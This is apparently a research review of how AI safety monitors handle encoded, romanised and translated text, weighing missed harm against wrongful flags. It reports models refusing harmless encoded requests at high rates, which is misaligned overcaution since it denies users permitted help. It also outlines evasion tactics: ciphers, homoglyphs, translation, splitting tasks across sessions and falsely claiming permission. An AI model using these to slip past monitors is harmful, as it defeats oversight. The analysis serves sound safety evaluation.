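|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as much harm in romanised text. Bin Safi's models likewise refused far less often in Arabizi than in Arabic script. Llama Guard 3 caught about 74 more unsafe prompts in romanised text but also flagged about 131 more safe ones. Most of the safe prompts were complaints about products, so many of the extra flags probably fell on customers asking a seller for help.

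A score for a whole language can hide this problem. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports fairly even results across Indian languages, but we can infer little from them about Bangla typed on an English keyboard. Kabir and colleagues generated the romanised and mixed prompts automatically and didn't check them by hand, so the error rates for real informal writing may differ.

### More flags don't mean better detection

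Llama Guard's results on romanised Bangla illustrate a wider problem with measuring only how much harm a monitor stops. In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers on requests about 13 risky chemical compounds and 13 control compounds with similar properties. They rewrote the requests in 16 ways, including translation into Welsh, Swahili, Khmer and Uzbek, without changing the task. They report admission rates, the share of requests that a classifier neither blocked nor held for review.

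| Classifier | Risky requests admitted | Control requests admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 74.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Nemotron Content Safety | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Llama Guard admitted the fewest risky requests, which makes it look safest if the controls are ignored. But it was slightly more likely to flag a control than a risky compound, with a true-positive rate of 26.0% and a false-positive rate of 34.1%. In one format it blocked every translated request in both groups, so its perfect true-positive rate there doesn't show that it can tell risky requests from controls.

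A classifier that can tell the groups apart should allow far more controls than risky requests. GPT-OSS Safeguard came closest to doing this, but the difference was only 1.9 points. The results don't isolate the effect of language, because the totals combine translation with other kinds of rewriting, and part of the difficulty may be knowing which compounds are dangerous.

### What each remedy costs

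A developer who wants to protect speakers of these languages without flagging them all could train the monitor on more languages, translate messages before checking them, or set a different threshold for each language. The table gives one example of each. Some of its figures, including those for translation, are estimates, explained below.

| Remedy | Example | Harm missed | Harmless messages flagged |
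|---|---|---|---|
| Better training | Romanised Bangla, IndicGuard compared with BanglaShield | 62.9% → 0.4% | 4.7% → about 3% |
| Accurate translation | Romanised Hindi, larger Qwen3Guard | 77% → about 9% | 20% → about 26% |
| Stricter threshold | Romanised Hindi, smaller Qwen3Guard | 72% → about 30% | 23% → 68% |

The rows come from different tests. The harmless Hindi messages were also deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would be wrongly flagged less often than in that test. Even so, the trade-offs are very different.

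**Better training** is the only one of the three that reduced both errors. Kabir and colleagues trained a small monitor, BanglaShield, on all three forms of Bangla. It missed at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form, and its published scores imply that it flagged roughly 2% to 3.5% of safe ones. These results probably overstate its accuracy, because the training and test prompts came from the same collections and most of the safe prompts followed a few templates. The training data also has to include the forms people actually write in. A version trained only on Bangla script correctly classified 88.5% of prompts in that script but only 43.3% in romanised text.

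A monitor may be able to cover many languages without examples from all of them. *CREST* (2025) describes a monitor for 100 languages that was trained on only 13, chosen to represent groups of related languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), adding examples from one low-resource language to a classifier for the Gemma model helped about as much in other low-resource languages as in that one. The benefit transferred less well for Llama. OMNIGUARD's results on languages outside its training data also suggest that broad coverage is possible. However, the number of languages in a monitor's training data can be a misleading measure of its coverage. PolyGuard's training included both Arabic and Hindi, yet its AUROC in Sabadin and colleagues' test was only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, not much better than guessing.

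As with ciphers, the training data needs harmless examples too, or the monitor may learn to flag the script itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a monitor with training data in 46 languages. To reduce the similar risk that the monitor learns to flag certain words, the data pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their topic and wording. Training can also reduce wrongful refusals by the model being monitored. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), multilingual safety training cut the share of harmless requests that a Llama model refused from 20.8% to 1.1% in Bengali, and from 22.0% to 4.9% in Basque, which wasn't among the training languages.

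**Translation** lets a developer keep using an English monitor. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that translating text into English before classifying it worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. The estimate in the table assumes that, with a perfect translator, Qwen3Guard would have the same error rates as it does in English. It would miss far fewer harmful messages but flag somewhat more harmless ones, because it could recognise alarming words in them.

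Real translators make mistakes, and a monitor won't flag a harmful request that has been mistranslated as "warm a car". Native speakers checked 945 translated prompts for Zhang, Patel and colleagues and rated 40 as poor or unintelligible. As with decoding errors, each mistranslation could cause the monitor to miss harm if the model answers the original prompt. Romanised text is harder to translate because the translator must first interpret the informal spelling.

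**Separate thresholds for each language** help when a monitor scores one language higher than another for no good reason. In a test by Sabadin and colleagues, a toxicity classifier typically scored harmless messages 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A shared threshold of 0.5 would flag most harmless Portuguese messages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that thresholds tested only in English give speakers of lower-resource languages less reliable decisions, without any sign that something is wrong.

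A stricter threshold can't help a monitor tell harmful messages from harmless ones, however. The smaller Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. When Sabadin and colleagues also counted that verdict as a flag, the share of harmless romanised Hindi messages it flagged rose from 23% to 68%. Its AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, so the share of harmful messages it caught would have risen by a similar amount, nearly all of it from flagging more of everything. The estimate of 30% missed comes from this calculation.

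Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translation and separate thresholds for different languages as possible remedies for agent monitors that overblock, but they did not test either. A developer would need labelled examples in each language to set a threshold or check that the threshold works. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, if the typical error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is ten points higher. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800 cases per language.

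## How often does flagging encodings stop legitimate users?

No AI company appears to publish how often its monitors stop harmless requests that contain encoded text. Claude's overall refusal rates don't measure this, because encoded requests are probably a small part of all traffic. The best measurements come from experiments on small open models, which refused from 6% to 100% of harmless requests in a disguised format, depending on the model and the format.

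### Who sends encoded text

People send encoded text for many ordinary reasons, and often somebody else chose the format.

| Who | What they might send | Who chose the format |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | An error log with a base64 string in it | The software that wrote the log |
| Security analyst | Part of a suspicious email attachment, to find out what it does | Whoever made the attachment |
| Historian | A transcribed letter in a diplomat's cipher | The diplomat |
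| Teacher | A request for quiz answers in a letter-shift cipher | The teacher |
| Puzzle maker | A treasure hunt with a clue in Morse code | The puzzle maker |
| Social media user | A post in Unicode's mathematical bold letters | The user, for the look of it |

The analyst is the hardest case for a content-based flag, because the attachment may really be malicious even though the analyst wants to stop it. The historian's request is also hard to judge, because the historian is asking for help with a letter that neither they nor the monitor can read.

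Other text only looks encoded. Hexadecimal is a way of writing numbers using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, and programs use it for colours, memory addresses and the raw contents of files. In hexadecimal, "tea" is 74 65 61. Git, a program for tracking changes to code, labels each saved version of a project with a commit hash, which it calculates from that version and which is usually 40 hexadecimal digits long. A list of recent changes can contain dozens of these hashes.

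A hash contains no message, since nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the files. But 40 hexadecimal digits could also encode 20 characters of text, so a monitor that checks only which characters appear can't distinguish a hash from encoded text. It would have to decode the digits and find that the result is gibberish.

### Anthropic's advice to its users

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, Anthropic warns users that base64 strings, git commit hashes, hexadecimal and other encoded data can trigger these filters. It advises users to avoid such content or to explain in the surrounding text how and why they are using it. The version for developers, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, suggests considering whether the encoded content is essential.

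Anthropic gives no rate, but a company wouldn't normally write this advice for a problem that almost never occurred. The advice also covers much more than Anthropic's 2025 rule about codes, which a programmer wouldn't break by pasting in a commit hash. Either Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5's filters broader instructions than that rule, or the filters learned to react to text that looks encoded.

It is unclear whether the advice still applies to newer models. Anthropic still published it in June 2026, and in May its developer page *Streaming refusals* still sent readers to the version for developers. The help pages for later models don't repeat the advice. As of October, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* (which also covers Fable 5.1) and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* (which also covers Opus 5.5) list the subjects that can trigger a classifier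 without mentioning encoded text. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's developer documentation from November, names five categories of refusal, none of them for encodings.

None of these pages withdraws the older advice, though. Most refusal categories name the suspected harm, so if a base64 string triggered the biology classifier, the developer would see only a biology refusal. Some refusals have no category. The newer classifiers may handle encodings much better, but the documentation doesn't show whether they do.

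Accidental encodings may also matter more now, because the classifiers on these newer models check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic tells users that content they didn't type can cause a block, so a user may be blocked over a string they never saw.

One user has claimed a much more severe problem. In March 2026, spookyuser (2026) reported in *base64-control-demo*, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, that any base64 string in a message made requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 fail, both in the apps and through the programming interface. A day later the project had no followers or copies, and no independent confirmation has turned up. A fault that affected every base64 string would have hit many programmers, so "any" is probably too strong. But if the claim is even partly right, the user pointed out,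 a stranger could interrupt an automated system, such as one that sorts customer messages, by sending it a harmless encoded string.

### Why a test needs harmless requests

Suppose the quiz host tests two models on 100 encoded attempts to get the answers and 100 harmless encoded messages. These counts are invented.

| | Cheating refused | Harmless messages refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model A refuses anything encoded | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
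| Model B usually reads the message first | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

If the host sends only the cheating attempts, Model A gets a perfect score and Model B gets 95%. The host would choose Model A, which turns away every innocent contestant who uses an encoding.

Most researchers who test encoded attacks fail to measure how often harmless encoded requests are wrongly flagged. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven papers on attacks that disguise a request, along with two standard tests of wrongful refusal. The two tests used only ordinary text. Only one of the papers, by Handa and colleagues (2025), disguised harmless requests and reported how many were wrongly flagged. In the worst combination of model and cipher, 40% were.

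Zhang, Xu and colleagues then ran a fuller test using JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. For example, a harmful request about defamation is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The matching prevents a model from doing well just by reacting to the topic.

They sent all 200 requests in plain text and then in three disguised forms:

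- Homoglyphs replace 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look almost identical.
- Fullwidth text uses the wide versions of ordinary characters found in East Asian typesetting.
- Zero-width text has an invisible character after every visible one.

Each disguised request followed a sentence naming the format. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the requests, and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each reply was a refusal. The test therefore measured the models' own refusals, with no separate monitor, but the same measure works for both:

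harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

If a refusal counts as a flag, the harm gap is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The gap is zero for Model A and 85 percentage points for Model B.

The judge also counted a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the disguised text. This happened so often with fullwidth and zero-width text that Zhang, Xu and colleagues based their comparison of the four models on homoglyphs. They also tried base64, but none of the models could read it.

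### What the four models refused

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, homoglyphs | Harmless, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama is a real example of Model A. It would rank first in a test that used only harmful requests, even though its harm gap fell from 82 points in plain text to zero. The same test would make Mistral look far safer when attackers use homoglyphs, because its refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose even more.

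With homoglyphs, the four models differed by at most 8 points on harmful requests but by up to 69 points on harmless ones. Some of the small difference on harmful requests seems to be real. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared Llama with Qwen using McNemar's test, which considers only the requests on which two models disagree. The two disagreed on seven requests, and Llama refused all seven. (The table's difference of eight probably comes from another run.) If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6%. But the difference is far too small to help anyone choose between the models.

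A model might refuse harmless requests because it can't read them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked this by asking the four models to decode the text and restate it. With homoglyphs, three of them decoded harmless and harmful requests about equally well, while Tülu decoded 78% of the harmless ones and 88% of the harmful ones. Llama could therefore read most of the harmless requests it refused.

A programmer with a hash in an error log should expect much lower rates than these, because the harmless requests tested were on sensitive themes and were disguised in full. Few people have an ordinary reason to write in Cyrillic look-alikes, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse such requests. Larger models may also behave differently.

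### Refusing the mention of an encoding

The disguised requests differed from the plain ones in two ways, because they contained strange characters and also came with a sentence saying so. To separate the two, Zhang, Xu and colleagues put the same sentence in front of plain text. These are the shares of harmless requests refused in that run:

| Model | Plain text | Plain text described as encoded | Homoglyphs described as encoded |
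|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% |

Llama's behavior depended mostly on the claim that the text was encoded, even when there was nothing to decode, while Qwen's depended on the characters and not the claim. Someone who asks Llama about encodings in plain English might therefore have problems that they would avoid with Qwen.

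Anthropic's advice to explain encoded content could backfire on a model like Llama. But the sentence in the experiment only named the format without giving a reason for using it, and a good reason might help.

The false-positive rate also depends on the format, even for a single model. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues used mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, while Tülu refused 44% and 6%. Qwen refused 86% and 9%, almost as good as its results in plain text, so a model can refuse most harmful encoded requests while refusing few harmless ones. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters and refused everything.

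### An improvement that the usual test misses

Tülu's developers released versions of the model from three successive stages of training. When harmless requests were written with homoglyphs, the first version refused 79% of them, the second 61% and the third 48%.

A test of harmful requests alone would not have shown the 26-point rise in the harm gap. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five requests that could be chance (p = 0.06) and, if anything, would suggest a loss of safety. Zhang, Xu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the 26-point rise by drawing 20,000 random samples of the requests and scoring both versions on each, which gave a 95% interval of 14 to 38 points.

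Tülu's harm gap in plain text rose by 25 points over the same training, so encoded requests remained about as far behind plain ones as before. General training to reduce wrongful refusals helped with encoded text too, but it didn't remove the disadvantage of using that format.

### Teaching a monitor both uses of a format

The obvious way to stop a monitor from learning to flag the encoding itself is to train it on harmless examples in the same formats too, and Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, describe a monitor trained this way. It comes from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and screens messages to and from AI agents. The list of risks behind its training data gives a risky and a harmless use of each format, including these:

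| Format | Risky use | Harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Decode a hidden instruction and carry it out | Decode "Hello World" and display it |
| URL encoding | Disguise the name of a cyberattack | Ask why a space becomes %20 in a web address |
| Stray characters | Break up a suspicious phrase with random digits | Ask about the delivery of order A7B3D |
| Swahili | Ask how to break into a network | Ask for help learning Swahili |

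To produce the training data, Li and colleagues gave 74 open language models descriptions of 160 kinds of risky request. For each description, the models wrote pairs of similar-looking messages, one risky and one harmless. Another model labelled every message, and Li and colleagues discarded those where its label differed from the original. They then translated the messages into other languages, and a more capable model checked all the labels again. Just over half of the 935,405 finished request examples were harmless.

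A monitor that flagged all base64 would get the harmless message in each base64 pair wrong, so training pushes it to use some other difference, which might still be superficial. In the base64 pair, the risky message asks the agent to "execute" the decoded text and the harmless one asks it to "display" the text, so a monitor could learn to react to the word "execute". Having 74 models write the examples should make such patterns less consistent.

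Li and colleagues don't report results for encoded messages separately, or any false-positive rates. But their scores are enough to calculate an overall rate. They give precision, the share of flags that are right, so:

harmless messages flagged = risky messages flagged × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

On its developers' own test, the largest version of the monitor flagged 98.64% of 29,474 risky messages, and 95.32% of all the messages it flagged were risky. It therefore also flagged about 1,427 of the 33,957 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of about 4%. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 33% on a second test, adapted from five public collections. The harmless messages in that test were probably unusually difficult because they came from collections built to study attacks. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 51% of them and caught fewer of the risky messages.

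The 4% may be too favorable, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because they wrote both the training data and the test. Pairing seems sensible, but a separate score for harmless base64, hashes and URLs would show much more clearly whether it works for them.

### Four guardrails on the same harmless requests

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, compared several defences on harmful and harmless requests disguised in the same ways. Their own defence had a model restate a disguised request in plain English and then respond to the restatement. If the model refused the restatement, the user received that refusal. Otherwise, the model answered the original request.

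They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two ways of hiding a request in a set of images, one of them a cipher based on colours. The harmless half of the test used 90 everyday requests in both formats. For comparison, they tested NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit from Nvidia.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o | 7% | 42% |
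| Restating, then GPT-4o | 6% | 17% |
| The restating check by itself | 14% | 6% |

NeMo and the restating defence stopped almost the same share of attacks, but NeMo refused about two and a half times as many harmless requests.

Most of the wrongful refusals in the restating defence probably came from GPT-4o itself, so a better check wouldn't have prevented many of them. The check refused 6% of harmless requests and GPT-4o alone refused 13%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would refuse 1 − (0.94 × 0.87), or about 18%, which is close to the 17% in the table. Broomfield and colleagues also reviewed the 6% by hand and found that most were mistakes by the automatic grader.

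Other models refused more often, including a Claude Sonnet model that refused 69% of the harmless disguised requests. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate ciphers with harm because ciphers appear more often in safety training than in the rest of their training. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are mostly of historical interest. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' later decoding defence, which worked in a similar way, had far higher refusal rates on deliberately borderline requests.

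### What a wrongful flag costs

A false-positive rate counts every wrongful flag as equal, but some cost the user a few milliseconds and others an afternoon's work.

After a refusal, the user may still get an answer from a weaker model. Claude's apps switch models by default for many flagged requests, but developers who build on Claude have to set this up themselves. Until they do, a request blocked at the start returns an empty reply. Anthropic sends it as a normal response with a refusal label, so a program that checks only for errors could miss the refusal. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in the categories where it measures few false positives, which don't include cybersecurity.

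In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers may interrupt work such as malware analysis, and invites security professionals to apply for access with less blocking. Checking who someone is can settle whether their request is legitimate when its format can't. But a teacher or a puzzle maker is unlikely to apply for access just to use a letter-shift cipher.

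Escalating a request delays it instead of refusing it. Li and colleagues' monitor can give a score in 45 to 57 milliseconds or write out its reasoning in 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, and they recommend the slower method for flagged cases that people will review. Most people would put up with a few seconds, but a program that sends 1,000 encoded files one after another and waits for the slower check each time would be delayed by one to two hours in total.

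Loss of work can be much worse. A classifier may stop a reply halfway through, and Anthropic tells developers to treat the partial reply as incomplete and discard it. *Handle streaming refusals* says the refusals will continue until developers remove or rephrase the message that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation. A programmer who has spent an hour on a fault may be unable to remove the error log, because the conversation is about that log. In the apps, a conversation that has been switched to the weaker model stays there unless the user switches back, and then the same message may set off the classifier again.

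Users can also learn to avoid the tool, either entirely or for certain tasks. Anthropic encourages this to some extent by suggesting that Sonnet 4.5 users leave out encoded content or use the older Sonnet 4. A programmer can often delete a commit hash without losing anything, but a historian trying to read a cipher can't leave it out.

Avoidance can make a monitor look better than it is, and none of these studies measures it. Suppose people send 100,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them harmless and encoded, and a monitor blocks 200 of those. If users give up on sending half of the encoded requests, the monitor blocks only 100. The share of all requests wrongly blocked falls from 0.2% to about 0.1%, although the monitor still blocks one in five harmless encoded requests.

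## How strongly does an encoding suggest bad intent?

Flagging encoded text costs some harmless users time or work. Whether that is worth it depends partly on how much more common encodings are in harmful exchanges than in harmless ones, where an exchange is one request and its reply. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = share of harmful exchanges with the feature ÷ share of harmless exchanges with the feature

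If the ratio is 1, the feature is equally common in both groups and is no evidence either way. If a monitor flags every exchange with the feature, the ratio is the monitor's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate.

The ratio alone doesn't give the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful. That also depends on the base rate, which is easiest to use here as odds, meaning the number of harmful exchanges for each harmless one:

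posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the format, and the posterior odds are the odds after the monitor finds the feature.

### Two flags on the same traffic

In this invented example, 10 out of a million exchanges are harmful. One monitor flags any encoded text, and another flags only requests for the model to reply in a private code.

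| | Any encoded text | Request for a private output code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful exchanges | 30% | 20% |
| Share of harmless exchanges | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Likelihood ratio | 60 | 20,000 |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | About 5,000 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flagged exchange is harmful | 0.06% | 17% |

The prior odds that an exchange is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. Encoded text is 60 times as common in harmful exchanges as in harmless ones, so its presence only raises the odds to 60 to 100,000, or about 1 to 1,667. The private-code flag catches one fewer harmful exchange but flags nearly 5,000 fewer harmless ones.

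How strongly an encoding suggests bad intent therefore depends heavily on what exactly the monitor flags, so asking whether encodings in general are suspicious is not very useful. The two flags catch similar shares of harmful exchanges, and almost all the difference in how strongly they suggest bad intent comes from how often harmless users trigger them.

The 0.001% rate would be hard to measure. A developer would have to check about 300,000 harmless exchanges and find no private codes to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.001%. If the rate were 0.01%, the flag would catch 2 harmful exchanges and about 100 harmless ones. That is ten times as many harmless exchanges as in the table, but still far better than flagging all encoded text.

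The absence of an encoding is weak evidence too. Seven of the ten harmful exchanges contain no encoded text, so finding none only lowers the odds of harm from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 142,000.

The same likelihood ratio can also lead to very different conclusions depending on how common attacks are. If half the messages sent to a test system are attacks, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and a ratio of 60 makes an encoded message 98% likely to be an attack. People who study jailbreaks see mostly this kind of traffic, which may be one reason encodings seem so suspicious to them.

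### What attackers have been typing

Real misuse seems to involve much less disguise than jailbreak research might suggest. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered from attackers' computers. The logs came from AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found no "sophisticated encoding" or elaborate tricks. Most of the time the attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

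Talos could read these logs because the attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). This probably biases the sample, since attackers careful enough to encode their prompts may also protect their logs. The sample also covers only cyber attackers, and Biasini calls it "a significant corpus" without giving its size. The word "sophisticated" doesn't rule out some plain base64, which Talos didn't count.

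The finding still makes sense, because encoding a request takes effort and can make the answer worse, so an attacker has little reason to do it if a plain request works. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* (2026) reports that the attackers in the logs also divided their work so that no single request looked harmful, a tactic that a format-based flag would also have missed.

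Reports from AI companies support this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage and fraud to weapons development. The written case studies describe people who split up tasks, chose vague or neutral wording, bought access through resellers or moved to other companies' models. None describes anyone hiding a request in base64 or a cipher. The closest case, a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning, involved translation.

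Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common any method is. They also include only misuse that Anthropic detected, so they may leave out cases where an encoding completely evaded its monitors.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar problem with ordinary-looking requests, such as translating a text or modifying code. Much of the activity it covers was in this "gray zone", where the same request could be innocent or part of an attack. Some of the banned accounts used Russian, Korean or Chinese, which millions of ordinary people also use.

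OpenAI also gives a rare comparison of harmful and harmless use, estimating that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. If both groups paste in the same sort of message, a monitor that flagged scam messages would be wrong in up to three-quarters of its flags. The estimate concerns a topic rather than a format, but a monitor that flagged encoded text could likewise wrongly flag an analyst who pastes in a suspicious attachment.

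### When the encoding is for somebody else's monitor

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 64.7% had used AI for techniques that disguise files or code, including base64 and XOR (a simple way of scrambling data with a key). This figure seems to contradict the points above.

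But these people wanted encoded malware that antivirus software wouldn't recognise. They could ask Claude for it in plain English, which a content-based monitor could read without decoding anything. The 64.7% is therefore weak evidence of how often people hide their prompts from an AI company's monitor. The figure also includes methods other than encoding, such as generating many variants of the same program.

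The 64.7% figure can't be turned into a likelihood ratio either, because Guru and colleagues looked only at banned accounts. The ratio would be about 65 if 1% of harmless accounts asked for similar help, but about 3 if 20% did. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to classify the activity, so the figure may not apply to all malicious accounts.

Disguising code didn't identify the most dangerous users. The broader category of avoiding security defences, which includes it, appeared in 84.4% of the accounts and was about as common among the lowest-risk users as among the highest-risk ones. Using AI to move between computers inside a victim's network was a much better sign of high risk. Only 54 accounts did this, and their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 overall.

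None of these reports gives figures for how often encoded prompts appear in harmful or harmless traffic, so people outside the companies don't know the likelihood ratio, and the companies may not know it either.

How strongly an encoding suggests bad intent probably varies by subject. In Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025, where strong classifiers blocked plain requests about chemical weapons, ciphers and encodings were among the most successful strategies. The attackers Talos described faced weaker safeguards and didn't need them. An encoding may therefore be better evidence of bad intent on a subject with strict safeguards than on one where simply claiming permission is enough to get an answer.

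### Matching the response to the evidence

A monitor that finds an encoding can do several things besides refusing. Whether a response is worthwhile depends on the odds that the exchange is harmful, the cost to a harmless user and the harm that the response would prevent:

respond if posterior odds > cost to a harmless user ÷ harm prevented

Suppose a developer would accept up to 1,000 wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful exchange. Refusing is then worthwhile if the odds that a request is harmful are better than 1 to 1,000. In the invented example, those odds are 1 to 5 for a request for a private output code, so refusing is worthwhile, but only 1 to 1,667 for encoded text, so it isn't. A response that prevents as much harm as a refusal but burdens a harmless user one-thousandth as much would be worthwhile at odds as low as 1 to a million.

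| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decode and check | Usually a short delay | Very little |
| Escalate | A delay, and sometimes a wrongful refusal | Weak |
| Log for account review | Some privacy, and possibly the account | Weak to log, strong to ban |
| Ask the user | An interruption | Moderate |
| Refuse | The answer | Strong |

Little evidence of bad intent is needed to justify decoding a message, because decoding lets a reader check the content instead of guessing what the format implies. The format matters again only when decoding fails.

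Escalating exchanges to a second check suits a flag that is often wrong. The encoded-text flag would escalate about 0.5% of exchanges, a small addition to the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe already escalated. This example assumes that the second check catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (again, invented figures). Per million exchanges, the system would then stop 2.7 harmful ones on average and wrongly refuse about 50 harmless ones. Refusing all encoded text would stop 3 harmful ones but wrongly refuse about 5,000 harmless ones.

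This works only if the second check adds new evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 90, and multiplying 60 by 90 gives a combined ratio of 5,400. If the second check had learned to treat base64 as a sign of bad intent, it would count the same evidence twice. At worst, it would flag everything it received, and there would again be 5,000 wrongful refusals.

**Asking the user** can help when the answer is easy to verify. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* describes a model's request in the Talos logs for either a link to a bug bounty programme, where a company pays people to find flaws in its software, or a written agreement defining the work. A genuine security tester could probably provide one of these, but someone would still have to check that it was real.

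An unsupported explanation is much weaker evidence. If 95% of harmless users and 80% of harmful ones can give a plausible reason for an encoding, hearing one reduces the odds that the user is harmful by only about a sixth. The Talos logs suggest that attackers are willing to give such reasons. Asking for a reason is also useless when an automated program sent the request and nobody is there to reply.

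In difficult subjects, even the full content may not show the user's intent. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that a classifier can't reliably infer intent in highly technical research with both peaceful and harmful uses. It also concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

Account review can reveal patterns that no single exchange contains. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges, so that it can disrupt threats without disrupting ordinary users. Account review is also well suited to finding someone who has split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces.

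Counting encodings across an account can mislead, however. If 0.5% of a programmer's exchanges contain encoded text, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the first 1,000 will, assuming they are independent. A record that an account has "used an encoding" would therefore apply to almost every busy programmer. Repeated flags can also be given too much weight. Two encoded messages would justify multiplying 60 by 60 only if the second were as informative as the first. It is less informative when, for example, a programmer's software writes base64 into every log, because that programmer will keep sending it.

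Reviewers also have limited time. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, the invented encoded-text flag would produce about 500,000 cases daily, and the private-code flag about 1,200. A review may come too late. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the operator of a banned platform regained access within days. That platform had used a service that retained no data, which helped hide the content from later investigation.

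**Refusing** a request because of its format alone requires the strongest evidence, and it may prevent less harm than it appears to. Biasini describes an attacker who switched from a restricted model to an unrestricted one, which completed the task. In the formula above, the harm prevented includes only what the attacker can't easily do elsewhere.

### Could a catastrophic risk justify refusing on weak evidence?

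The formula seems to allow refusing every encoded message if the possible harm is severe enough. If one of the harmful exchanges could help someone kill thousands of people, a developer might accept a million wrongful refusals to prevent it. Odds of 1 to 1,667 would then be far above the 1 to 1,000,000 needed to justify refusal.

Escalation alone doesn't answer this objection. In the example, refusing everything stops 0.3 more harmful exchanges per million than escalation does, but causes about 4,950 more wrongful refusals. That is 16,500 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful exchange stopped, so a developer willing to accept a million to stop one would still prefer refusing everything.

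Refusing many harmless encoded requests makes sense only for a few subjects, such as biological weapons. A developer could be strict about encoded text when the rest of the conversation concerns dangerous biology, without refusing every error log that contains base64. This distinction is harder to draw when nothing else in the conversation reveals the subject, and the case for refusing text that nobody can decode is then stronger.

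A more serious problem is that attackers can change their behaviour once they know about the rule. OpenAI found that one scam network removed em-dashes from its messages, apparently because people had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing. An attacker who has another way to get an answer could drop base64 almost as easily, but a programmer can't as easily change the format of logs that other software produces.

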